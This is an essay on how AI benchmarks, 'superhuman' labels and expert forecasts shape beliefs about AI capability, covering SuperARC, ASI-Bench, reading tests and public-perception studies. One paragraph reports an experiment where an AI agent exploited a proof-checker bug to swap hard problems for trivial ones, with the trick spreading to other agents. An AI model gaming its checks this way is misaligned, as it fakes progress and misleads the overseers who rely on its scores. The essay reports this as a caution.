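ChatGPT-4.5 scored highest of the chatbots on 100 sequences, with 0.042. It answered every sequence correctly, but always by listing positions. The version of Gemini that copied every sequence scored 0.008. Newer models did worse, and ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 all scored zero because all their answers were wrong. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), the team's leader, Hector Zenil, agreed that companies optimise new models for tests based on human intelligence and neglect deeper kinds.

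That explanation is hard to accept for a score of zero, because a model that can write working software can copy a short string of digits. More likely, the newer models tried to find a rule and failed, which this test scores lower than copying, or their answers were parsed incorrectly. The scores also fell during a period when AI began to solve open mathematical problems. Zenil himself called some of those solutions very creative, though he credits them partly to the symbolic tools that developers now attach to language models. But if systems can get much better at mathematics while their SuperARC score drops to zero, the score is a poor guide to scientific ability.

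The ranking depends heavily on the weights of 1, 1/10 and 1/100. Claude 3.7 answered 81% of the sequences correctly and Claude 3.5 only 20%, but both scored 0.033 because Claude 3.5 found a real rule for 6% of them. With weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4, Claude 3.7 would score about 0.16 and Claude 3.5 about 0.06. Gemini, which only copied, would beat both with 0.19.

Copying a sequence is sometimes the best possible answer. There are about a million sequences of 20 zeros and ones, but only 1,023 binary descriptions with fewer than ten digits. So fewer than one sequence in 1,000 can have a description less than half its length, and most follow no useful rule. If some of the test's harder sequences are close to random, a model that copies them is answering correctly but gets almost no credit.

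Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues' own method received the only perfect score in their results. It runs a vast number of tiny programs and records which sequences they produce. The researchers say the method excels "by design", and it also supplies the measure of compression used in the scoring. It shares its row in the results with AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run, so AIXI's part of the perfect score can't have been measured.

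Zenil told Nautilus that a superintelligent system would have to be "superhuman and flawless". This is stricter than the usual definitions in one way, since a single mistake would disqualify a system even if it was far better than all of humanity. It is much looser in another, since the study treats its own method as an example of superintelligence, although that method only analyses sequences and similar data. That method is closer to the perfect checkers program than to anything Good or Bostrom described. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues accept that a system could excel at SuperARC and have no common sense or social intelligence.

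Still, unlike most benchmarks, SuperARC never runs out of harder questions, because a computer can generate sequences of any complexity without anyone having to know the answers in advance. Genewein and colleagues consider this approach a possible way to keep measuring systems beyond human level.

### ASI-Bench: a title without a threshold

SuperARC reduces science to short sequences, whereas *ASI-BENCH* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives AI systems whole research projects. More than 40 experts spent over 31,000 hours on the benchmark, which has 60 projects in 11 fields, from astronomy to medicine. Each project comes in four versions with the same data, goal and scoring but different amounts of help.

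In one project, the system receives recordings of a changing pattern and must predict how the pattern will look later. The first version of the task supplies the equation behind the pattern and a detailed method for solving it on a computer. The second describes the type of equation and suggests suitable methods. The third gives only the data and the goal. The fourth adds distractions, including wrong guesses about the equation and chatter about sports and deadlines.

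| Help given | Average of 18 systems | GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.9 | 71.8 |
| General approach only | 29.1 | 49.6 |
| Goal and data only | 26.6 | 51.6 |
| Goal and data, with distractions | 27.0 | 50.4 |

Removing the detailed instructions lowered the systems' scores by 21.8 points on average, and removing the general approach as well lowered them by only another 2.5. Zhou and colleagues conclude that systems can often choose a sensible method but struggle to turn it into a working procedure. But part of the drop may occur because the full instructions specify the choices the project's authors made. Without them, a system could make different but reasonable choices and get a result that matches theirs less closely.

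The software around the model also affected the scores. Kimi K2.7 averaged 19.7 across the four versions with its maker's own software and 27.3 with Anthropic's Claude Code. All these results predate GPT-6 Astra, so the best current systems may do considerably better.

Despite its name, ASI-Bench has no threshold for superintelligence, and Zhou and colleagues report no human baseline. A score of 51.6 could be better or worse than a typical scientist would get on 60 projects in 11 fields, most of them outside the scientist's expertise. The AI systems also averaged less than an hour per project, which few scientists could match.

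Even a score of 100 would not establish that a system is superintelligent. Zhou and colleagues write that superintelligence requires AI to create new knowledge, but every project in the benchmark needs a reference result that its authors can reproduce. A system with a perfect score would therefore have independently reached results that people already had. That would be strong evidence that it can do research without supervision, but much weaker evidence that its research ability exceeds that of humans.

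### Why a written test has a human ceiling

No test with an answer key can show that a system knows more than all the key's authors combined, because a system that knows slightly more than they do gets the same score as one that knows a thousand times more. But the authors together can know far more than any one of them, so a test can still measure knowledge somewhat beyond any individual's. Nearly 1,000 people contributed to Humanity's Last Exam, and presumably none of them could answer more than a small part of it. A system that answered every sound question correctly would have broader expert knowledge than any person alive.

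The usual solution is to write harder questions, but this works only as long as somebody can answer them. Genewein and colleagues expect comparisons with human solutions to become useless for telling superhuman systems apart. They consider designing a finite, practical benchmark for general intelligence above human level an unsolved problem. They also point out that people might not recognise a superintelligence if they gave it only ordinary tasks.

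One proposed definition of superintelligence imagines 20,000 experts working on one problem for ten years. This definition doesn't help much with testing. If each expert were paid $100,000 a year, the human baseline for that single problem would cost $20 billion and take ten years to produce.

Benchmarks have an even lower ceiling in fields where nobody can check an answer. If a system recommends an economic policy that every expert on a panel rejects, its score will be the same whether it is wrong or is right for reasons the experts missed. If a country tries the policy, the results may take 20 years to appear, and nobody will know what would have happened without it. Answers in much of ethics, strategy and law are similarly hard to check. Training a system to please such a panel may also make it better at persuading experts than at being right.

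Automatic checks don't need a panel, but they can fail in other ways. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical statements. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some of the other agents objected, tried to warn the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Anyone looking only at the scores would have mistaken the trick for rapid progress in mathematics.

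### Are people the wrong yardstick?

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, whose authors include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, raises a more basic objection, that human performance is an arbitrary reference point because evolution shaped people for a narrow range of tasks. Magnus Carlsen is often considered the best chess player in history, but ordinary computer programs beat him easily. The paper argues that he is good at chess only compared with other people, and that people in general are bad at it. It also argues that people think their own intelligence is general because they don't notice the tasks they can't do.

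Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have replied that the human brain is extremely general, because with enough time, memory and data it could in principle learn anything a computer can. The paper argues that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that people can learn only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks. Both claims can be true. For example, a person with a pencil could eventually carry out the steps of a chess program, but would run out of time in a real game before finishing the first move.

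The paper proposes the goal of "superhuman adaptable intelligence", in which a system could learn to outperform people at anything they can do and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. The paper's measure is speed of learning, which would reward a system for surpassing people in its own way.

But the definition still depends on human performance, which the system has to learn to exceed. It also covers only tasks with "utility", a term the paper deliberately leaves undefined. People who disagree about whether poetry is useful would test a system on different tasks.

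Measuring speed of learning also requires a threshold. Suppose one system wins 80% of its games after ten rounds of practice at a new game, but never gets above 85%. Another needs 50 rounds to reach 80% and then rises to 99%. The first learns five times as fast if the target is 80%, but the second is faster if the target is 90%, because the first never reaches it.

The objection is strongest as advice to researchers, who have little reason to stop at human level or copy human weaknesses, but is weaker as an argument about the word "superhuman", which by definition compares something with people. Workers wondering whether a machine can replace them and governments wondering whether they could control it also need to know how it compares with people.

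### Measures without a ceiling

Some measurements can keep improving after a system has passed every human. Speed is the simplest, if the target is fixed and the score is uncapped. The raw number of actions in ARC-AGI-3, unlike the capped score, would distinguish GPT-6 Astra from a later system that needed half as many. But that number can't fall indefinitely, because every game takes some minimum number of moves to win.

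Head-to-head contests can measure higher levels of skill than a fixed test can, because the opponents improve too. If one chess program is 400 Elo points above the best human and a second is 400 points above the first, the second is 800 points above the human, even if they never play each other. This assumes that strength against one opponent carries over to others, which isn't always true, as the attack on KataGo showed.

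Developers could turn some useful work into a contest between AI systems. In the "setter-solver" tests that Genewein and colleagues list among their candidates, AI systems write the questions. For instance, two systems could each write 100 problems for the other, and each would have to be able to solve its own. If system A solves 70 of B's problems and B solves 40 of A's, A is probably stronger. No person needs to know the answers as long as software can check them. The result doesn't show that either system is better than people at anything people care about, since the problems might be obscure puzzles that happen to suit one system.

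Open problems allow AI systems to be compared with human achievement. When a system solves a problem that specialists have worked on for decades, its solution can't have come from an answer key. The recent run of solved mathematical problems is the best example so far. A solution is stronger evidence when people had tried hard to find one, because some problems stay open only through neglect. A fair test would fix a list of problems in advance, record how much effort people had already put into each, and compare the rate of solutions before and after AI. Progress on such problems is irregular, however, so a developer might wait months to learn whether a new system is better than the last. Outside mathematics and computing, checking a solution may also require an experiment.

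Hassabis has suggested testing originality by giving a system only the information that Einstein had in the early 1900s and seeing whether it can come up with general relativity. Genewein and colleagues connect this to the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between exploring an existing set of ideas and creating a new one. They class AlphaGo's most famous move, which astonished professional players, as exploration and general relativity as creation. The test would be hard to run cleanly, because a single later physics text in the training data could reveal the answer. It also has a human ceiling, since the best possible result is to match Einstein. But it would test an ability that most benchmarks don't measure.

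A last possibility, which Genewein and colleagues consider, is to define superintelligence as the point at which a system does as well alone as with a large group of humans helping it. This definition compares the system with and without human help, rather than against humans, and researchers can repeat the comparison as both people and machines improve. People could still contribute on AppSci-Bench, but chess programs are probably well past that point, because a grandmaster who overrules a top program will usually choose a worse move.

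Genewein and colleagues chose their other definition partly because this one sets an even higher bar, and partly because readers might conclude that people would have no role left. People would still have to decide which results are worth having. The comparison also needs a task with room for improvement, since nobody can help a system that already scores 100%.

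## How the labels change what people believe

Most people never see a benchmark's questions or scoring rule. They hear that an AI has beaten humans at something and guess what else it can do. The word "superhuman" may affect that guess, but so do habits people have learned from judging one another.

### Machines that "read better than humans"

In January 2018, systems from Microsoft and the Chinese company Alibaba each beat the human score on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Newsweek's headline was "Robots can now read better than humans, putting millions of jobs at risk". CNN reported that computers were getting better than humans at reading.

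People matched the answer key exactly on 82.30% of SQuAD's questions, Alibaba's system on 82.44% and Microsoft's on 82.65%. The test had roughly 9,500 questions, so Alibaba's lead over people was only about 13 questions. People were still ahead on SQuAD's second measure, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, with 91.2 against 88.6 for Alibaba and 88.5 for Microsoft.

Robin Jia and Percy Liang of Stanford University had already shown in 2017 that systems of this kind could score well without reading carefully. They gave each passage an extra sentence that resembled the question but didn't answer it. Asked which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, one system correctly answered John Elway. When the extra sentence mentioned a quarterback named Jeff Dean who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", it answered Jeff Dean. Across 16 published systems, the average score fell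 from 75% to 36%. People's scores fell from about 93% to 80%, partly because the test used whichever of several added sentences produced the worst answer.

The two systems in the headlines were newer than those Jia and Liang tested, and may have done somewhat better. But Jia and Liang's result was public six months before the headlines, and it was a good reason to doubt that a system with a high SQuAD score could read in the ordinary sense.

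Newsweek's headline moved from a score on one benchmark to a claim about reading in general, and from there to a claim about jobs. The second step is still common. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said in a 2026 keynote, published in AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the public tends to misread rising benchmark scores as a sign that AI agents will soon take everyone's jobs.

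### What people infer from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people generalise from what they see a model do. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these examples, with questions from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects such as mathematics, law and logic.

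For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate. Most people don't treat a right answer about a television sitcom, for example, as evidence of whether a model can add. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's minds. BERT predicted a revision 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one, so mistakes seem to affect beliefs more than successes do.

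Some of the revised beliefs would have been reasonable about a person but were wrong about the model. People who saw Llama-2 70B solve an economics problem about saving and spending became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then got an arithmetic question wrong. It also correctly worked out one footballer's position after a series of swaps, but failed on a nearly identical question about her teammate.

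Because of such mistakes, a more capable model can give worse results in use. In an example from the study, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. Someone who sees the second model solve a multivariable problem may give it all three kinds of question. If there are equal numbers of each, it gets 67% right. The first model gets 100% right because its user gives it only arithmetic.

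Vafa and colleagues estimated how well people's expectations would match the performance of eight real models. If users relied on a model whenever they were more than 50% confident in it, GPT-4 had the best match, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. If they required 99% confidence because mistakes had serious consequences, GPT-4 had the worst match. But this is weak evidence that GPT-4 was worse than the others, because the scores in that case ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 and came from BERT's predictions about 500 pairs of questions, not from people using the models.

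The low scores for all eight models are more informative. When mistakes are very harmful, the measure depends almost entirely on how confident people are about questions the model gets wrong. That confidence averaged a little over 60% for every model, so people had little idea which questions any of them would get wrong.

### Success on hard tasks and failure on easy ones

People have a good reason to be impressed when another person solves a hard problem. Suppose that half the students in a class are strong and half are weak. Strong students solve 60% of hard problems and 99% of easy ones, while weak students solve 10% and 80%. If a student solves a hard problem, the chance that the student is strong rises from 50% to

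0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 86%

If a student fails an easy one, the chance falls to

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.2) ≈ 5%

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people reason about AI in the same way, even when it doesn't find the same things hard. They call this "human projection", and describe it with a formula for how difficult a task seems to be for an AI:

perceived difficulty = *λ* × (difficulty for people) + (1 − *λ*) × (difficulty for the AI)

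If *λ* is 0, people judge the AI correctly. If *λ* is 1, they assume that it struggles with exactly what people struggle with.

The researchers collected 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with roughly 70% for adults recruited online. A problem's difficulty for people barely predicted whether ChatGPT would solve it. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every difficulty level, including ones that nearly everyone could do.

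Another 911 people in the study then predicted ChatGPT's results for pay. When the share of people who got a problem wrong was 10 percentage points higher, participants rated ChatGPT's chance of solving it about three points lower. A separate group predicting another person's results rated that person's chance 6.5 points lower. So people relied on human difficulty about half as much for ChatGPT as for a person, although it was nearly useless for predicting ChatGPT's results. They also raised their estimates more after ChatGPT solved a hard problem than an easy one, and lowered them more after it failed an easy problem than a hard one.

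These habits affected how people used AI even after a lot of practice. In a second experiment, 117 participants made 60 choices about whether to give a problem to a person or an AI, and saw the result each time. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard problems. But when the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up giving it everything. When it appeared as a "black box" with no human traits, only 15% did.

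Failures can put people off in the same way. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 parents and expectant parents mistakes made by a real parenting-advice chatbot. All the answers were equally useless, but some were mistakes a person might make and others were bizarre. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, a reply about where to install it is an understandable mistake, while a reply about baby food is a bizarre one. After seeing bizarre mistakes, 39% of participants chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% after understandable ones. Only 1.3% of the first group (about six people) and 3.3% of the second (about 15) used it afterwards, so there is little evidence about real use.

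A more recent experiment found a weaker effect. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that drew diagrams and made mistakes on either the simplest or the most complex ones. Participants then bid to use the tool, knowing they would receive 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one mistake in ten and 21 cents after five. It was 23 cents when the mistakes were on easy diagrams and 25 cents when they were on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

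The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The difference in bids went in the direction Dreyfuss and Raux would predict, and the experiment was designed to detect a gap of about five cents. Participants could also see a clear pattern in the mistakes, and Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a tool with strange weaknesses if they know what the weaknesses are.

Benchmark makers often choose questions that people find hard, which encourages people to infer a model's other abilities as they would a person's. Many will assume that a model that scores 98% on research mathematics can also organise a calendar, or that a chatbot that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" can't do mathematics.

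Some generalising from AI results is justified, however. Kearns found, across thousands of models, that those that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and today's best models would presumably solve nearly all of the 414 school problems. The mistake is to assume that a model will have the same pattern of strengths as a person. People may even expect a machine's abilities to be more uniform than a person's. Participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, a 2023 experiment, expected an AI teammate to do better on average than another person and to vary less between topics such as art and mathematics.

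### Does the wording itself matter?

These experiments show how people react to what an AI does, but a headline only describes what the AI does. Critics have long worried that human-like descriptions make AI sound more capable than it is. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 815 people in the United States.

Each participant answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. The articles were about either language models or recommendation systems, and each came in two versions with the same content. One said that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The questions covered who is responsible for harm, whether people might lose control of AI, whether it will replace workers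 such as doctors, how well safety tests work and whether AI is good for society.

The human-like wording made almost no difference. The evidence favoured little or no effect on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. With about 360 people reading each kind of wording, the study would probably have detected an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation, so any immediate effect is likely to be smaller than that. Years of exposure could still have a larger effect.

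Another 97 participants read articles warning that AI could be catastrophic. Afterward, they had a much worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. This shows that a single reading session can change opinions, and suggests that people respond more to an article's claims than to its verbs.

This experiment tested human-like wording, not the label "superhuman", so its result may not apply to it. A model described as "thinking" could be just as capable as one described as having "mechanisms", whereas "superhuman" is itself a claim about ability. The label is therefore closer to the content of the warning articles than to the wording that Hou and colleagues varied.

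No published experiment seems to have directly tested how calling an AI system superhuman changes what people believe about it. Researchers could show two groups the same benchmark score, tell only one group that the system is superhuman, and ask both to predict how it would do on other tasks. The nearest evidence comes from earlier research, cited by Anthis and colleagues, in which people's reliance on an algorithm depended on whether the researchers called it a novice or an expert.

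*The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022) tested whether an AI's stated accuracy affects how often people agree with it. Participants had to tell real faces from computer-generated ones with an AI's help. When the researchers falsely said that an AI with 60% accuracy was right 90% of the time, people agreed with it slightly more often. But they agreed more with an AI that really was 90% accurate, even when the researchers said it was 60% accurate. A stated score can therefore change trust a little, but people also notice how well a system performs when they can watch it work, which someone who only reads a headline about a medical AI can't do.

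Polls show that the public at least distinguishes between the labels. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. According to Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 49% of them expected "expert-level" AI within two years, and the same share expected "superhuman" AI within five. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The results don't show what respondents thought either term meant.

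### "All tasks" and "all occupations"

Experts' forecasts can also shift by decades with the wording of a question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the results of a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, conducted by the research group AI Impacts in October 2023. Some researchers estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others, chosen at random, estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

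The gap is hard to justify, because an occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is difficult to see which occupation would be left. Yet two earlier surveys found the same pattern:

| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
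| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason but point to two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon's whole job may have brought to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" did not.

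The 2024 preprint of the paper adds that respondents may have thought of physical work only when they read "occupations", or assumed that employers would have to adopt the machines. That assumption contradicts the question, which told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, makes the same mistake when it describes the occupations question as requiring economic deployment.

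Another possibility is that the word "task" makes AI researchers think of benchmarks. Their field measures progress with short, well-defined tasks that have a scoring rule, and machines were improving quickly on those in 2023. An occupation also includes working out what needs doing, which benchmarks mostly leave out. This explanation would fit the gap between GPT-6 Astra's scores on exams and on freelance projects, but nobody has tested it against the others.

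The form of the question also affected the forecasts. Some respondents gave the year by which all tasks would have a 50% chance of being automatable, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave a probability for each of several fixed years, and their combined answer was 34 years away.

Readers usually hear only the earlier date, which is the one for tasks. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* is typical. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that the tasks date had been far more widely reported than the occupations date. He recommends merging the two questions, and with his other changes to the method, this gives a median of 2073. He also thinks reports should give a range, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Merging makes selective quotation harder, but if respondents understood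 the questions as two different events, 2073 doesn't estimate when either will happen.

Grace wrote in July 2025, in the forum thread *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025), that results from a 2024 survey should be out soon. The 2026 review still treats the 2023 survey as the latest large one. The 2023 survey's forecasts predate almost every system discussed here, so they are now better evidence of how wording affects forecasts than of what will happen.

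### What experts say in 2026

Newer surveys define their terms more carefully. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The survey defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert put the chance of such a system before 2100 at 80% and expected it in 2050 if it happens.

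The question uses precise percentiles, but its answer depends on when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. A panellist has to predict both what AI will be able to do and how willing colleagues will be to say so. If experts are slow to accept the label, the forecast date will be later than the date such a system first exists.

The same survey contains evidence that experts underestimate progress. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. METR reported a figure of 3.1 hours on 8 May, while the survey was still open and nearly eight months before the forecast date.

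A small survey in October had very different results. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said AGI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. Only 6% said superintelligence existed, and 52% thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough.

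The October survey used a definition of AGI that was much easier to meet than the spring one, had different respondents and took place after the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Any of these could explain the earlier dates. Because there were only 103 respondents, the true share of similar researchers who think AGI exists could easily be from 15% to 31%, even if the sample was representative.

### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

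OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at a news conference on 3 September 2026 that people would look back and date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and that "it might be about this model", referring to Astra (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). Other technology executives had recently made similar claims.

Brockman stopped short of a declaration, and whether he was right depends on the definition of AGI. Astra's results on freelance projects and office assignments count strongly against his claim under the definition in OpenAI's own charter, but the claim is much more plausible under Genewein and colleagues' median-person definition. A listener who heard only "AGI" couldn't tell which definition Brockman had in mind.

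ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, and Stanford AI researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy objected to how OpenAI had reported Astra's results. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was 98.6% in a draft for journalists and 99.9% on the published page. After the launch, OpenAI also changed Astra's reported rate of false statements from 4.2% to 2.0%, then changed it back. Reuel and Hardy attributed the changes to "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test with slightly different settings in search of the highest score.

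The 1.3-point change on ARC-AGI-3 has little bearing on what Astra can do, since both figures are near the maximum. The other change is more serious because it halved an error rate that users might rely on. Both changes show how a company can choose among several defensible numbers when it knows the highest will make headlines.

The testing company Artificial Analysis gave Astra a score of 61 on its overall index, tying it with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Fable 5.1 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored higher. Astra also fell in the company's ranking for workplace tasks. Live Science presents these results as contradicting OpenAI's, but both could be accurate, because a model can improve enormously at learning games and mathematics while improving little at customer service. Neither an average nor a single high score shows that difference.

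The article also describes the software behind the 99.9% score as unavailable to OpenAI's rivals, but Google and Anthropic models have since scored nearly as high with their own adapters.

### Overstating and dismissing

People misjudge AI in ways that support both worries about exaggerated labels and worries about complacency. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews evidence that people overestimate AI in many professional settings and underestimate it in others. In one experiment it cites, people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. Other studies, with more than 56,000 online participants, found that consumers discount an algorithm's advice on subjective matters even when it is better than a person's.

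The results of Dreyfuss and Raux's second experiment imply that rejecting the AI loses more correct answers than overestimating it. With ten easy problems and ten hard ones, giving each kind to whoever does it better produces 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 for giving everything to the AI and 10.1 for giving everything to people. Someone who overestimates the AI therefore loses about one correct answer, while someone who rejects it loses about four. The study of computer-generated faces also found a large loss from distrust. People who knew that their AI was 90% accurate still got only 65% right, because they often ignored it.

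Overstating a system's ability is more dangerous where a wrong answer does serious harm and nobody checks it. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, a person should rely on a system only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. The label "superhuman" doesn't show that a system is that reliable. Microsoft's MAI-DxO was far better than physicians on very hard cases, but it was right only 83% of the time.

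That rule makes sense only if the person can safely do without an answer. A patient with a serious illness needs a diagnosis, and the physicians in that comparison were right 36% of the time. Refusing to use the system because it falls short of 90% would leave the patient relying on the less accurate physicians. The better reason for caution about MAI-DxO is that it was tested on simulated cases.

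For forecasts and public policy, dismissing progress now looks like the bigger risk. Critics of benchmarks were right that high reading scores didn't show general understanding, and many people reasonably applied the same doubt to mathematics. But within three months of Astra's launch, AI had proved several famous conjectures. Someone who had learned from the SQuAD headlines to ignore every claim of superhuman performance would have been unprepared.

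Exaggeration can also cause complacency. If companies announce AGI several times and people's lives hardly change, the public may stop listening before a system arrives that does change them. ARC Prize's statement about Astra avoided both problems by describing a large advance and explaining what its games leave out, although "not AGI" was probably the part most readers remembered.
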